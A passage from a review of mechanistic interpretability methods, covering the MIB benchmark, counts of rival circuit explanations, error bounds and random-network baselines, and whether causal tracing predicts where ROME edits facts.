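
MIB applies the same idea to methods instead of individual circuits. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a given variable. Both have public leaderboards, with a private test set to discourage overfitting. The table shows some of the circuit results on the indirect-object task. Distance is the area between the curve and $f=1$, so lower is better. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks an edge in a known circuit above an edge outside it. These values come from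 a network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit, as in InterpBench.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP with swapped prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG with swapped prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
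| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate patching effects. Information flow routes involve no intervention and keep an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input.

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average across tasks and models. On the distance measure, methods based on swapped prompts clearly beat both mean ablation and the method without interventions. But Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours these methods, because it also scores every circuit by swapping prompts. On the known circuit, mean ablation did slightly better than swapped prompts, and the method without interventions tied with EAP-IG. Patching every edge separately, the most direct use of Pearl's definition, did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples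 for this slow method, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

This result comes from one small artificial network, so it doesn't show that interventions are unnecessary. Such networks may lack backup components and interactions between components, so tests on known circuits are more useful for ruling out bad methods than for confirming good ones.

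In the other track, distributed alignment search (DAS) did best. Its interchange intervention accuracy for the position of the right option in multiple-choice questions averaged 77 percent across layers in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 63 percent for selecting individual coordinates of the activation and 51 percent for selecting sparse autoencoder features. DAS trains on this score, so its lead is unsurprising. The low score for sparse autoencoders is more useful because they are a popular method. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the benchmark increases their confidence in "real progress". The benchmark does show that some methods consistently beat others, but a high rank does not prove that the variable exists, since a learned alignment can score well on a false hypothesis.

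### Counting the rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the evidence ever singles out one explanation, using networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes the XOR of two inputs.

The researchers first looked for circuits that still give the right answer with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits its activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. Starting from an algorithm also failed to produce a unique explanation. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had perfect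 matches.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

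These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit, so many of the 85 may be variants of one mechanism. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there is little data for ruling out alternatives. But the perfect matches for two different algorithms are a real conflict, and similar conflicts occur in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two studies that gave seemingly valid explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task, but with contradictory mechanisms.

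Better interventions can sometimes remove the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of an OR gate whose inputs, $A$ and $B$, both copy $X$, which is 0 or 1. Under zero ablation, the circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$ and the circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly. But setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, while the circuit with only $B$ still predicts 0. This rules out that circuit, and the same test on $B$ rules out the circuit with only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both. The test is an ordinary patch from another input. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing circuits.

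### Error bars and dead salmon

A score from a few thousand patched runs is an estimate, and Asiaee's main contribution is a way to bound its error. If a researcher decides in advance to run $n$ tests, a standard inequality gives 95 percent confidence that the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}},$$

or 0.019 for 5,000 tests. In practice, researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, which makes this guarantee invalid. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often someone looks. The simplest version widens the margin to 0.046. Another version narrows it when the scores vary little, and reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

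On the indirect-object task, Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, with a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. These estimates are precise, but a recovery of 0.964 for the set of three heads doesn't mean that three heads can do the task. That set contains only name movers, so restoring their outputs supplies the finished answer. Asiaee says the method addresses estimation and cannot show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

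A related question is whether the same analysis would find something where there is nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from networks with random weights, and proposes running every analysis on such networks too. If $T$ is the score of an explanation and a researcher repeats the analysis on $B$ random networks, the p-value is

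$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough to reach 0.048.

One experiment trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, which would have been a positive result by the older standard. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on the same layer of 100 randomly reinitialized copies, probably because random layers still preserve a lot of information about which words a review contains.

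This experiment used probes, not interventions. Activation patching has some protection because an untrained network rarely shows the behaviour being studied, as Vig and colleagues found with gender bias. Learned alignments lack this protection if the map is flexible enough. Newer work has not clearly improved on older work in its treatment of uncertainty. Michel and colleagues tested their heads for significance in 2019, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers typically report interchange intervention accuracy as a single number with no margin of error.

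### Does tracing a fact predict where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which layers to edit when changing a fact in a language model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this works for individual facts. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, then applied Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, at various layers to replace each fact with a false one. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the tracing effect is largest.

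Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, the layer usually edited, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation in edit success on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the share explained. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy inputs that tracing uses, which is the case furthest from practical use.

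Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison using ad hoc ablation, locating facts by setting activations to zero, and the results again did not predict where editing would work.

Hase et al. (2023) conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a forward pass, while an edit at another layer may override that information. The tracing results can therefore be correct without showing which layer to edit. Tracing was more useful for choosing a position in the sentence. It identified the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

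Some localization claims have led to successful predictions. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that repeating the correct name would make GPT-2 small err more often, and it did. The prediction relied on knowing what the circuit's attention heads do, whereas causal tracing showed only where effects were large.

### Three readings of this record

Causal theory may have made these failures visible. Méloux and colleagues could count rival explanations only because earlier work had defined exactly when an algorithm matches a network. The theory also gave researchers a way to measure how noising and denoising differ. Without it, they would have had two importance scores and no explanation for the difference. But much of the best criticism needed little causal theory. Shi and colleagues used ordinary hypothesis testing, Hase and colleagues used regression, and comparisons with random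 networks were already common in research on probes.

A less friendly reading is that causal vocabulary lent authority to claims that still depended on unstated choices. One piece of evidence is that researchers treated hand-found circuits as the correct answers when testing automatic search methods, although two of those circuits failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes a component's indirect effect, which is a well-defined quantity with one correct value, from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component. The claim about location does not follow from the effect, because other components may also be sufficient. A paper can calculate the effect correctly and then discuss the location as if it were equally certain. "Unstated" is often too strong, though, since Miller and colleagues could reconstruct the choices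 from the papers they examined.

On the pragmatic reading, usefulness matters more than either point. The best example is ROME, whose edits work even where tracing gives the wrong location. Méloux and colleagues mention another example, from the debate over DAS. Makelov and colleagues argued that a direction found by DAS could misrepresent the mechanism, and part of the reply was that such a direction still lets researchers predict and control the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one true set of parts. Biologists choose whether to study organs, cells or molecules according to what they want to explain, without asking which level is the real one. On this view, having several explanations of one network is a problem only if they are equally unhelpful for what someone wants to do with it.

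This is a good reason not to demand a single explanation for every purpose. The other tests are still needed, because a method can appear useful by chance, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat practical usefulness as only one of several signs of a good explanation. Rival explanations can also matter in practice. In the network where $A$ and $B$ both copy the input, an engineer who accepts the circuit with only $A$ and disables $A$ to stop a dangerous behaviour will find that the behaviour continues through $B$.
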